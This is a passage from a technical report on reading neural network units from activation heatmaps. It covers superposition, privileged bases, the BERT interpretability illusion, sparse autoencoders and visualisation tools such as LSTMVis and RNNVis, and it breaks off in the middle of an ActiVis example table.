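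The most ambitious example is Topo-Omni, which places all of its layers on one continuous sheet. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues made it from an existing model that handles text, sound and video (*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, 2026). When they suppressed the 10% of vision units most selective for faces, the model almost completely stopped identifying faces but still did well on bodies, scenes and objects.

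The cost in performance varies:

| Network | Test | With layout | Without layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Grammar (BLiMP) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TopoLM | Language understanding (GLUE) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | Classifying images | 59.6% | 61.2% |
| Topo-Omni | Questions on image, sound and text (OmniBench) | 43.78% | 43.70% |

Apart from the grammar score, TopoLM's error in predicting the next token was 3.075 instead of 2.966, which makes its perplexity about 12% higher. Rathi and colleagues' claim that the layout causes virtually no loss in performance therefore seems generous. A stronger layout tends to reduce performance more. One of Deb and colleagues' image classifiers lost 25% of its performance at the strongest setting, though their language models performed close to the ordinary versions.

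Training a network to have a layout also changes its activations. Deb and colleagues found that the activations varied in fewer independent ways as the layout got stronger. They see this as an advantage over rearranging the units of a finished network, which leaves its activations unchanged. But it is a drawback for someone who wants to understand an existing model, because the easily readable map belongs to a different model.

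Topo-Omni comes closest to avoiding this, since its training rewarded it for reproducing the original model's outputs, which probably helps explain why its score didn't fall. But it gets its sheet by passing each layer's activations through an extra table of learned weights, so each point on the sheet shows a weighted sum of the activations of many original units rather than the activation of any one of them.

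## Does a single unit have a meaning that its heatmap can show?

A heatmap row can show what a unit means only if the network stores something in that unit. Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell seems to be an example. But a network can also spread a feature (any property of the input that it represents) over many units, and then no reordering or rescaling of the rows will give that feature its own row.

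### Two features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units and has to store two features. Feature a is 1 inside a quotation and 0 elsewhere, and feature b is 1 inside brackets and 0 elsewhere. The layer could give each feature its own unit, or it could store these two mixtures:

u₁ = (a + b) / √2, u₂ = (a − b) / √2

| Place in the text | a | b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
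| Quotation | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brackets | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Quotation inside brackets | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Unit 1 is the same red in a quotation as in brackets, and unit 2 is white both in plain text and in a quotation inside brackets. Neither row tracks either feature, but both features can be recovered exactly from the two units, since a = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and b = (u₁ − u₂)/√2. The next layer computes weighted sums of the units anyway, so it can use a and b as easily as if each had its own unit.

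Looking at the inputs with the highest activations would be even more misleading. Unit 1 peaks in quotations inside brackets, so it would look like a detector for that rare combination.

With only two units, a patient reader could still work out the code from the pair of colours, but this is unrealistic in a larger layer. A feature of strength 1 spread evenly over 512 units changes each by 1/√512, or about 0.04, which is too faint to notice in any row.

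### When the units are an arbitrary choice

Going from a and b to u₁ and u₂ is a change of basis, which describes the same point using different axes. Here the axes turn by 45° and one of them flips. Whether a network could do this to a whole layer and still compute the same output depends on what it does with the activations next.

If a network writes to and reads from a vector h only through tables of weights, we can replace h with Mh, for any invertible matrix M, without changing what the network reads. We multiply every table that writes to h by M on the left, and every table W that reads from h by M⁻¹ on the right. Each reading is then (W M⁻¹)(M h) = W h. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that a network looks up for each word. Some directions in them are meaningful, such as the difference between "man"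 and "woman", but there is no reason for the 7th number to mean anything by itself.

An activation function that acts on each entry separately prevents this mixing, though it allows reordering, as the previous section showed. For example, two tanh units might both have a weighted sum of 1. Mixing the sums first gives 1.41 and 0, which tanh turns into 0.89 and 0. Applying tanh first gives 0.76 and 0.76, and mixing these gives 1.08 and 0. The results differ, and a tanh unit cannot output 1.08 because its outputs lie between -1 and 1.

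Even then, flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit changes only its colour, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). An LSTM cell has the same symmetry, which would explain how Donnelly and Roegiest's retrained sentiment unit could come out with its sign reversed. For a ReLU unit, doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weights makes its row twice as strong without affecting the output. So a ReLU unit isn't more important than another just because its row is darker.

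Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis privileged if something in the architecture makes its axes special, and they reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, takes the same line and says that calling the dimensions of any other basis neurons has no meaning. For the networks in this report, that gives:

| Rows of the heatmap | What acts on each row separately | Can one mix the rows freely? |
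|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of a simple RNN | tanh, at every step | No |
| Cell state of an LSTM | The gates and tanh | No |
| MLP neurons of a transformer | The activation function | No |
| Residual stream of a transformer | Almost nothing | Yes, by rotation |

The last row includes the word "almost" because of the rescaling before every block. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so a rescaling that depends only on length doesn't interfere with the rotation.

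A heatmap of the residual stream is therefore one of infinitely many equally good pictures of the same vectors, and in theory its rows are no more worth examining than random mixtures of them. The architecture does distinguish the rows in a heatmap of MLP neurons, so it is reasonable to ask what a neuron means, though there may be no simple answer.

### Rows that stand out anyway

Trained transformers don't quite follow this theory. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations always appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533, whereas a large feature pointing in a random direction would spread over all 4,096 dimensions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a milder case in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 dimensions had activations beyond ±6.

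They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is higher when a set of numbers has more extreme values and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of each token's vector should have a kurtosis of about 3, but the measured value was far higher. It fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same vectors at random, so the extreme values depend on the particular axes that the model uses.

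Next they trained models with a fixed random rotation wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. These models did as well as the ordinary one, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3, so a transformer doesn't need special dimensions to work well. Changing the rescaling step to treat all directions alike did not remove the outliers. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which treats the axes as special because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

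Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with a simpler algorithm whose steps don't depend on the choice of axes. Kurtosis rose more than 100 above the normal value with Adam and stayed at the normal value with the other algorithm, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. They call this result conclusive, and it is convincing for a model of that size, but the same test would be too expensive on a model like LLaMA2-7B.

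So a few rows in a heatmap of the residual stream can stand out for a real reason, but that reason seems to lie in how the model was trained. A row can stand out without representing anything a reader could name.

### More features than units

The right rotation would give a heatmap with one feature per row, but only if there are no more features than rows. Elhage, Hume and colleagues use the term superposition for having more features than rows, and they built tiny networks to see when it happens.

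Each network compresses a list of n features, x, into m numbers and then tries to restore it:

h = W x, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance. A feature is zero with a set probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, with some interference between them. A network without the ReLU never stored these extra features.

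Three features in two units are enough to see how it works. The directions in this invented example are 120° apart:

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network reads out a feature by multiplying the two activations by the feature's row, adding the results and applying ReLU. If only A is active, the readout for A is 1. The sums for B and C are each −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The same works for B or C alone, so the network can recover any one of the three exactly.

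The readout is inaccurate when two features are active at the same time. If B and C are both active, the activations add up to −1 and 0, and the readout gives each feature half its true strength. This matters little if the features are rare. If each is active at 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more are active together at about 0.03% of tokens.

On a heatmap, unit 1 is deep red for A and the same pale blue for B and C. Unit 2 distinguishes B from C but is white for A, as it is when no feature is active. No rotation can give each of the three features its own row, because there are only two rows.

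Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and of cars. Superposition is one explanation for why such units are common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, but they report that units with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes polysemantic units as a pervasive problem in the best current models.

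### An illusion in BERT

People usually guess a unit's meaning by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the guess can depend on which texts people search. They tested BERT, an older language model, in the version with 768 numbers in each hidden state. They used the final hidden state at a marker that BERT places at the start of a sentence, so each unit has one activation per sentence.

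They did this for 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora (164,246), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and online novels (198,085). On Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they were statements about past events that opened with a date, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list on its own looks like good evidence that the unit has a simple meaning, but the three lists have nothing obvious in common.

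To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen unit, some contained those that scored highest along a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 units), and others contained sentences picked at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether the set was random.

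| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| The top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences are real, since they are far more common there than in random sets. But they changed from source to source, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four sources. This average is rough because there were only five to eight unit sets from each source.

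The most important comparison is between the first two rows, where a random mixture of units was just as readable as a single unit. Finding a pattern in a unit's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the unit is special. The theory of privileged bases would predict this result, because the 768 numbers are BERT's residual stream. For the same reason, the experiment is weaker evidence about MLP neurons.

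#### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each source covers a different narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from its hidden states with high accuracy. The sentences that lie furthest in a given direction therefore come from a different region for each source.

That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar hidden states. If one question about a song has a high activation, other questions about songs probably do too, and they fill the list even if the unit has no connection with music. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues scored how close the top sentences came to being as similar to each other as they were to their nearest neighbours. The average was 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where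 they hadn't. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are very low on a scale up to 1, so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

Unusual sentences make the lists even less informative. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of them. The illusion persisted when these sentences were left out.

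The third cause is the annotators. One reported 1.6 patterns for every set, while another reported 0.56.

BERT's units may still have some stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each group. For 1.9% of the pairs of unit and word, the word's frequency steadily rose or steadily fell with activation in all four sources. That share is small, but chance alone would almost never produce it. Words like "can", "is" and "are" appeared most often in these pairs, and a reader would not pick them out from a list of ten sentences about songs.

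#### More varied texts and narrower claims

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that varied data and a more careful choice of units may avoid the illusion altogether. They searched 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts they checked included prompts from at least two parts of the collection, and usually from three or more.

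They also studied only MLP neurons whose output weights closely match the vector for one word. When such a neuron is very active, the model usually predicts that word next. This claim is about the neuron's effect on the output and comes from the weights, so it depends less on which texts a researcher happened to read.

Neo and colleagues admit that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text, and that they did not study weaker activations. One neuron in their examples promotes the word "number". One part of the model activates it for rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another part activates it for "mobile number" or "passport number". A heatmap would show both uses in the same colour, hiding this difference.

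### Testing a description

We can check a description more directly by using it to predict activations on new text. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write and test descriptions, much as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-4o. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the procedure to pictures. The score is again the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

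This is a big improvement on judging a coloured passage by eye, but a good score can hide a missing meaning. In this invented example, a unit responds to closing brackets and, a little less, to years, while the description mentions only brackets:

| | the | cat | ) | in | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.75, even though the description leaves out half of what the unit responds to. It would have been perfect if the test text had contained no years.

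In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested a more exact description of a neuron than an English sentence. For each MLP neuron in a six-layer language model, they took ten of its top-activating passages and cut each one to the shortest stretch that kept at least half the activation. They then replaced words one at a time to see which ones affected the activation. From this they built a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the tokens that must come before them, and used it to predict where the neuron would exceed half of its maximum activation in ten other passages.

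| Layer | Share of predictions that were right | Share of real cases predicted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

F1 combines the other two numbers, and a perfect score is 1. By layer 5, most of the predicted activations were false alarms. The test was also fairly easy, because the new passages came from the same list of top examples and the model had a special activation function that makes neurons more likely to have a single meaning.

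A unit's meaning is hard to read from its heatmap partly because deeper neurons depend on longer stretches of text. One neuron in layer 4 responds to text about reptiles, but only if "category: reptiles" appears nearby, and more strongly if the passage contains a word ending in "idae", as the scientific names of animal families do. A heatmap would show where this neuron is active but not which words caused the activation.

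Another neuron seems to respond to any sequence that repeats an earlier one. Foote and colleagues found it by searching their graphs for tokens that appeared both as a trigger and as its context. It became active on many unrelated tokens, so it would look polysemantic on coloured text. A unit that looks meaningless on a heatmap may therefore have a meaning that depends on how tokens relate to each other.

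### Colouring learned features instead

The main reply to all these problems is to stop colouring units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its list of features from a large collection of hidden states, and a heatmap can then have a row for each feature. For a hidden state e, it computes

z = σ(W_enc (e − b_pre) + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder, which turns the hidden state into a longer list z. The function σ is often ReLU, so many entries of z can be exactly zero. The second line is the decoder, which computes an approximation of the hidden state from z. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the b terms are learned or fixed offsets.

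Training favors a z with few active entries and an ê that closely matches e. The simplest design limits the active entries by penalizing the sum of the entries of z. Other designs keep only a fixed number of the largest entries, or add features one at a time until they reach a limit.

The example with three features in two units shows why this can work. If the SAE has three entries, with the three rows of that table as its directions and offsets of zero, then when only B is active, the hidden state is (−0.5, 0.87) and the encoder gives (0, 1, 0). A heatmap of z has a row for each of A, B and C, and each row is red only when its feature is active. The SAE also handles rotation, because it can learn directions that point anywhere.

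In the example, the heatmap would also show B and C too faintly when both are active, because the encoder gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). From these values, the decoder rebuilds (−0.5, 0) instead of (−1, 0).

Another, more basic assumption is that each concept corresponds to a direction. Chiaburu and colleagues cite work arguing that some concepts need several dimensions or interact with each other. Training an SAE also does not guarantee that its directions match anything people would recognise.

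#### A longer list

SAEs make the size problem worse. Chiaburu and colleagues trained theirs on image models whose hidden states have 384 or 768 dimensions, and each SAE had 12,288 features. At ten pixels per row, 768 units fill about seven screens and 12,288 features fill 114. The features are in as arbitrary an order as the units, so scrolling through them is no more informative.

Sparsity is supposed to compensate, because the software can hide every feature that is zero. How much this helps depends on the design. Chiaburu and colleagues tried three, and these are the average numbers of active features for one patch of a picture:

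| Design | Share active | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | About 50% | About 6,100 |
| Keep the largest | About 20% | About 2,400 |
| Add one at a time | 0.8% | 100 |

Only the last design leaves fewer numbers to look at than the hidden state had. With the first design, a reader who wanted to see everything active in one patch would have about eight times as many coloured squares to look at as before, or sixteen times as many for the smaller hidden states.

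#### Are the features easier to read?

Chiaburu and colleagues describe the evidence as inconclusive. They cite several studies in which SAE features were easier to interpret than units, and several others in which the features turned out to be unstable or fragile. Their own scores for image models ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the design, the model and the pictures. They compare these with earlier results for text by Huben and colleagues and for proteins by Gujral and colleagues:

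| What the SAE features came from | Language model that wrote and tested the descriptions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | About 0.15 |
| Whole proteins | Claude 3.5 | About 0.66 |
| Amino acids | Claude 3.5 | About 0.63 |
| Pictures | Gemma | 0.02 to 0.43 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the data, networks and language models differ. Still, a typical description of a text feature predicted very little of what the feature did, even after features had replaced units. A low score can also come from a poor description of a clear feature. For pictures, the language model received only a written caption for each patch, so it had no access to anything the caption left out. The captions carried some information, because shuffling them lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero.

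An SAE can also rebuild hidden states very well without being readable. The SAEs accounted for at least 89% of the variation in the hidden states in every setting, including the one whose descriptions scored 0.02.

For one image model, Chiaburu and colleagues compared SAE features with the original units directly:

| Layer | Description score, features | Description score, units | Similarity score, features | Similarity score, units |
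|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.299 | 0.297 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.397 | 0.277 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.297 | 0.238 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| Final | 0.349 | 0.276 | 0.050 | 0.060 |

Features have higher description scores than units in every layer except layer 2, where the two are level. Units do slightly better on the similarity score, which measures how alike the pictures that activate a feature or unit are. For the description score, the researchers tested at most 200 units per layer and had to drop any whose real and predicted activations were all zero, which removed 181 in layer 2 and 127 in layer 8. The averages for units in the earlier layers are therefore based on the small number of units left.

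#### Asking people

Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a user study. They chose two features among the most active in a set of bird photographs, one for bare branches and one for water. Participants saw five pictures with a feature's activation marked on each patch as low, medium or high, and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then marked the 16 patches in each of ten new pictures with the activations they expected.

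The researchers kept 16 of the 21 people who started. Most of them correctly named branches and water, which is good evidence that people can read a feature from an overlay like this. Predicting the activations was harder, and their scores averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. People and the language model tended to do well on the same pictures among the 14 where a correlation made sense, but with so few pictures the strength of that link is very uncertain.

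The study makes the features look easier to read than they probably are. The researchers left out participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know", even though these were the people for whom the display had failed. The two features were also among the most active, and both were for familiar objects, so they are unlikely to be typical of all 12,288. The study didn't examine the original units in the same way, so it can't show that features are easier for people to read than units are.

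Participants spent an average of 25 minutes on the two features, and the researchers stopped at two to avoid overloading them. At that pace, one person would need about 2,560 hours to go through every feature of a single SAE.

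## Which displays keep the individual units but make large states manageable?

Visualisation researchers have built displays that help readers decide which units to look at when there are too many to look through. These displays filter the units, group them or make them searchable, while still letting the reader inspect a single unit.

### Selecting units with a phrase

In LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues draw each unit as a line instead of a coloured row. All the lines share the same vertical axes, one for each word, so the order of the units no longer matters. In an early prototype, users selected lines by marking an interval on each axis, but this was slow for long phrases and felt disconnected from the text.

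In the final version, the user drags across a phrase and sets one threshold, and the tool keeps the units whose activations stay at or above it for the whole phrase. The user can also require those units to be below the threshold at the word just before the phrase, the word just after it, or both.

Here are invented activations for six units, with "a little prince" as the selected phrase and a threshold of 0.3:

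| Unit | of | a | little | prince | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 31 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Units 3, 7, 9 and 20 are on throughout the phrase. Unit 12 is excluded because it falls below the threshold at "little". If the user also requires units to be off at "of", unit 20 is excluded too, which leaves 3, 7 and 9. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would leave only unit 9.

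Unit 31 follows the phrase as closely as any of the selected units, but the tool leaves it out because its activations are negative. This is a weakness, since the sign of a tanh unit or an LSTM cell is arbitrary. A network that stored the same information with the opposite sign would give a different selection.

Some units will also pass the test by chance. If each unit in a layer of 650 were on for a fifth of the words, independently of everything else, about five would be on for any three words in a row. Real activations tend to persist from one word to the next, so the number is probably higher.

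### Finding passages that match

To check whether the selected units are related to the phrase, LSTMVis searches the rest of the dataset for passages where the same units are on. It ranks candidate passages by the size of the overlap, |S₁ ∩ S₂|, between the selected units, S₁, and the units that are on throughout the candidate, S₂. It breaks ties first by the smaller union, |S₁ ∪ S₂|, and then by passage length.

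With S₁ = {3, 7, 9}, four invented candidates rank like this:

| Rank | Units on throughout the candidate | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 7, 9, 15, 22 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3, 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, 7, 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The third candidate shares units 3 and 7 with the selection, so its overlap is 2. Their union, {3, 7, 9, 12}, has four members. This candidate ranks below {3, 7} because unit 12 is on but isn't in the selection.

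However, extra units only matter in a tie. A passage where 300 units are on, including 3, 7 and 9, would rank above one where only 3 and 7 are on, even though it has little in common with the selected phrase. Dividing the overlap by the union would prevent this, but it would also rank {3, 7} above the candidate with all three selected units and two extra ones (0.67 against 0.60).

The tie-break usefully tends to extend matches for as long as the shared units stay on. Adding a word to a passage can only remove units from S₂, so a longer version with the same overlap has the same or a smaller union and ranks at least as high.

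A text of a million words has about 500 billion passages, so the tool scores only those in which a minimum number of the selected units are on. It shows the best 50, one per row, and can colour their words by the number of shared units or by an annotation such as part of speech. The annotations help a user quickly see whether the matches have something in common, such as all being noun phrases.

### Parentheses and noun phrases

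Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on their artificial parenthesis language, where they knew what the network had to track. Most of the lines moved at parentheses and stayed fairly flat in between. When they selected "(4", the start of a stretch at nesting level four, the method matched other level-four stretches of various lengths. This is a good check that the method can find a property known to be present.

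The test on English was harder because nobody had taught the network grammar. It had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The researchers selected the phrase "a very marked improvement", with the units switching off at "improvement". All the matches shown were noun phrases, although they began with different words. When the researchers selected a stretch beginning with "has invited", the matches were the beginnings of verb phrases.

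They then computed, outside the tool, the on-off pattern for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus. A two-dimensional plot of these patterns largely separated the two phrase types, which makes it unlikely that the first examples were just lucky choices.

It's less clear what the network has learned. Noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words, so a network that only registered the last word or two might also separate them. To test this, one could classify the phrases using only their words and check whether the activations separate them better. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool can help users form such a hypothesis but can't confirm it.

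Selecting a phrase reduces hundreds of lines to a few, which gets around the line display's 500-unit limit, but the user has to know which phrase to select. The researchers also tried reducing the number of units automatically, by pruning or combining dimensions, but decided against it because users found the results harder to interpret without the connection to the data.

### Grouping units with words

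Ming and colleagues argue that parallel coordinates don't scale to hundreds or thousands of units either. Their tool, RNNVis, starts from a summary of how each word affects each unit, so the user doesn't need to choose a phrase first.

The summary is the expected response, the average change in a unit's activation when the network reads a given word. Suppose the word "not" occurs three times in a text:

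| Occurrence of "not" | Activation before | Activation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The expected response of this unit to "not" is (−0.5 − 0.7 − 0.3) / 3 = −0.5. RNNVis describes a unit by the words with the largest expected responses in absolute value, so it includes negative units, which LSTMVis misses. For an LSTM, it calculates responses from changes in the cell state.

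The reason for using changes is that they add up to the final state. If the hidden state starts at zero and the network classifies a text from its last hidden state h_T, the score for a class with output weights u is

u · h_T = u · Δh_1 + u · Δh_2 + … + u · Δh_T

where Δh_t is the change at word t. Each word's change therefore makes a separate contribution to the score. If the unit above has an output weight of 2, the first "not" lowers the score by 1 through this unit.

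Averaging a unit's responses over contexts can hide what the unit does. Suppose a unit is at 0.9 inside quotations and −0.9 outside them, and the text uses the same character to open and close a quotation. The unit changes by +1.8 at each opening mark and −1.8 at each closing mark, so its expected response to the quotation mark is zero. Its expected response to every other character is also zero, because it doesn't change at those characters. This is the most famous kind of readable unit, yet it would appear to do nothing. RNNVis can also show the spread of a unit's responses, which would reveal these changes, but only to someone who had chosen to inspect that unit.

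#### Co-clustering

The expected responses form a table with a row for each word and a column for each unit. RNNVis groups the rows and the columns at the same time, which is called co-clustering. This small invented table shows the idea:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| with | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| she | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| for | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

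Each number in the table is the strength of a link between a word and a unit. If we group "he" and "she" with units 1 and 3, and "with" and "for" with units 2 and 4, the links within the groups add up to 4.4 and the links between them add up to 0.4. Spectral co-clustering looks for a division like this without trying every possibility. It rescales the table so that units and words with strong links overall don't dominate, uses a matrix decomposition to give each word and unit a short list of coordinates, and groups those that are close together.

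Each unit appears as a small coloured square, and the squares of a cluster form a rectangle that Ming and colleagues call a memory chip. Each cluster of words appears as a word cloud. When the user clicks on a word, the colour of each square shows that unit's expected response to it, from blue for negative to orange for positive.

This is still a heatmap of units, but it saves space by dropping the time axis and packing the units in two dimensions. Two thousand squares of 10 × 10 pixels would cover only about a tenth of a 1,920 × 1,080 screen, while a state heatmap of 2,000 units would have about half a pixel per row on the same screen. Ming and colleagues say that their version can handle up to 20 clusters and 2,000 units, but they don't report testing how well people can read it at that size.

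Lines connect the rectangles to the word clouds, and each line's thickness depends on the average expected response between the two clusters. Positive and negative values can cancel in this average, as they can when a heatmap is shrunk. In one LSTM, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. If the algorithm put two such units in the same cluster, their average response could be close to zero and the line might disappear.

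Each word in a sentence has a small bar chart with one bar per cluster. The upper part of a bar shows the cluster's total positive activation and the lower part its total negative activation, so the two can't cancel. Both totals are divided by the number of units. The chart also shows how much each total has just changed and how much of the previous activation remains.

This restores some of the context that the expected response omits. In a network trained on restaurant reviews, "though" caused a larger change towards negative sentiment in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than in the same sentence with its halves swapped. "Though" followed praise in the first version and a complaint in the second.

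#### Comparing an RNN with an LSTM

An expert working with Ming and colleagues used RNNVis to compare networks trained on the same newspaper text, each with two layers of 600 units. The simple RNN's squares had much stronger colours than the LSTM's, and its bar charts showed larger changes from word to word. The expert suggested that the LSTM remembers information for longer partly because it updates its memory less.

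This is plausible, but the display compares hidden states in one network with cell states in the other. The RNN's hidden states must lie between −1 and 1, while cell states have no such limit, so a change of the same size doesn't mean the same thing in both. The researchers also didn't test whether larger updates made the RNN forget sooner.

Such a display can easily suggest an explanation that the performance results don't support. The GRU's responses had a shape and range closer to the LSTM's, which Ming and colleagues offer as a possible explanation for why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly. In their own experiment, however, the two performed differently. The GRU's perplexity on the test text was 116.4, close to the RNN's 119.9 and far from the LSTM's 93.5.

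#### The missing negative words

The most practical result came from restaurant reviews. Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. They used 80% of 20,000 short reviews for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The network classified 88.6% of the test reviews correctly.

When the expert divided the units and words into two clusters, one word cloud was clearly positive and the other clearly negative, but common negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing. The expert suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well, and a look at the code showed that the dataset had about three positive reviews for every negative one. The researchers then oversampled the data, repeating negative reviews until the two classes were equal. The retrained network scored 91.91% on its test set, and "worst" and "bad" appeared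 in the negative word cloud.

The diagnosis was right, although counting the labels would have revealed the imbalance faster. The 3.3-percentage-point improvement is harder to interpret because the two figures may come from different kinds of test set. With about 2,000 test reviews, it is too large to attribute to chance.

If the researchers balanced the test set as well, the improvement could be larger than it looks. For example, if the original network classified 95% of positive reviews and 69.4% of negative ones correctly, it would score 88.6%, the reported figure, on a test set with three positive reviews for every negative one. It would score only 82.2% on a balanced test set.

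Copies of the same review may have ended up in both the training set and the test set, which would be more worrying. Ming and colleagues don't say whether they oversampled before or after dividing the data. With a 3:1 ratio, each negative review has to appear about three times. If the copies were then divided at random among the training, validation and test sets, a negative review in the test set would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one copy in the training set. Nearly half of the test set would be reviews that the network had been trained on.

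The two errors push in opposite directions, so we can't tell from the published figures how much the fix helped. A fair test would set aside the test reviews first, oversample only the training set, and run both networks on the same test reviews. It would also report accuracy separately for positive and negative reviews, because the expert's suspicion was about the negative ones.

#### Four interviews

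Ming and colleagues also interviewed two machine learning researchers and two graduate students. After an introduction to RNNVis, the four compared the GRUs trained before and after oversampling. All four correctly guessed which was better and could explain that the GRU trained after oversampling captured more obviously negative words.

This is encouraging but limited, because four people guessing between two options would all be right one time in 16. The difference was also particularly easy to see, since it consisted of a few missing words. One of the researchers at first mistook the rectangles for separate layers of the network.

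RNNVis only works for text, because it needs words to average over. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to networks that predict air pollution in Hong Kong in *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast*. The networks' inputs are hourly measurements, such as wind speed or nitrogen dioxide, in 40 surrounding areas. The researchers divide the values of each measurement into ranges and compare how a unit's activations are distributed in each range. A unit that behaves differently in strong and light wind is sensitive to wind. They then cluster the units and the measurements separately.

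### Comparing inputs instead of time steps

For many questions, the order of the words matters less than which inputs the network treats alike. *ActiVis* (2017) presents a tool for this, which its developers designed with more than 15 researchers and engineers at Facebook. Its main display is a table with neurons as columns. A row can be a single input or a whole group of inputs, such as everything in one class. Here is an invented example from a network that sorts questions by topic:

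| | Neuron 12 | Neuron 85 | Neuron 301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions about places | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All questions about people | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A question about a place that the network got wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

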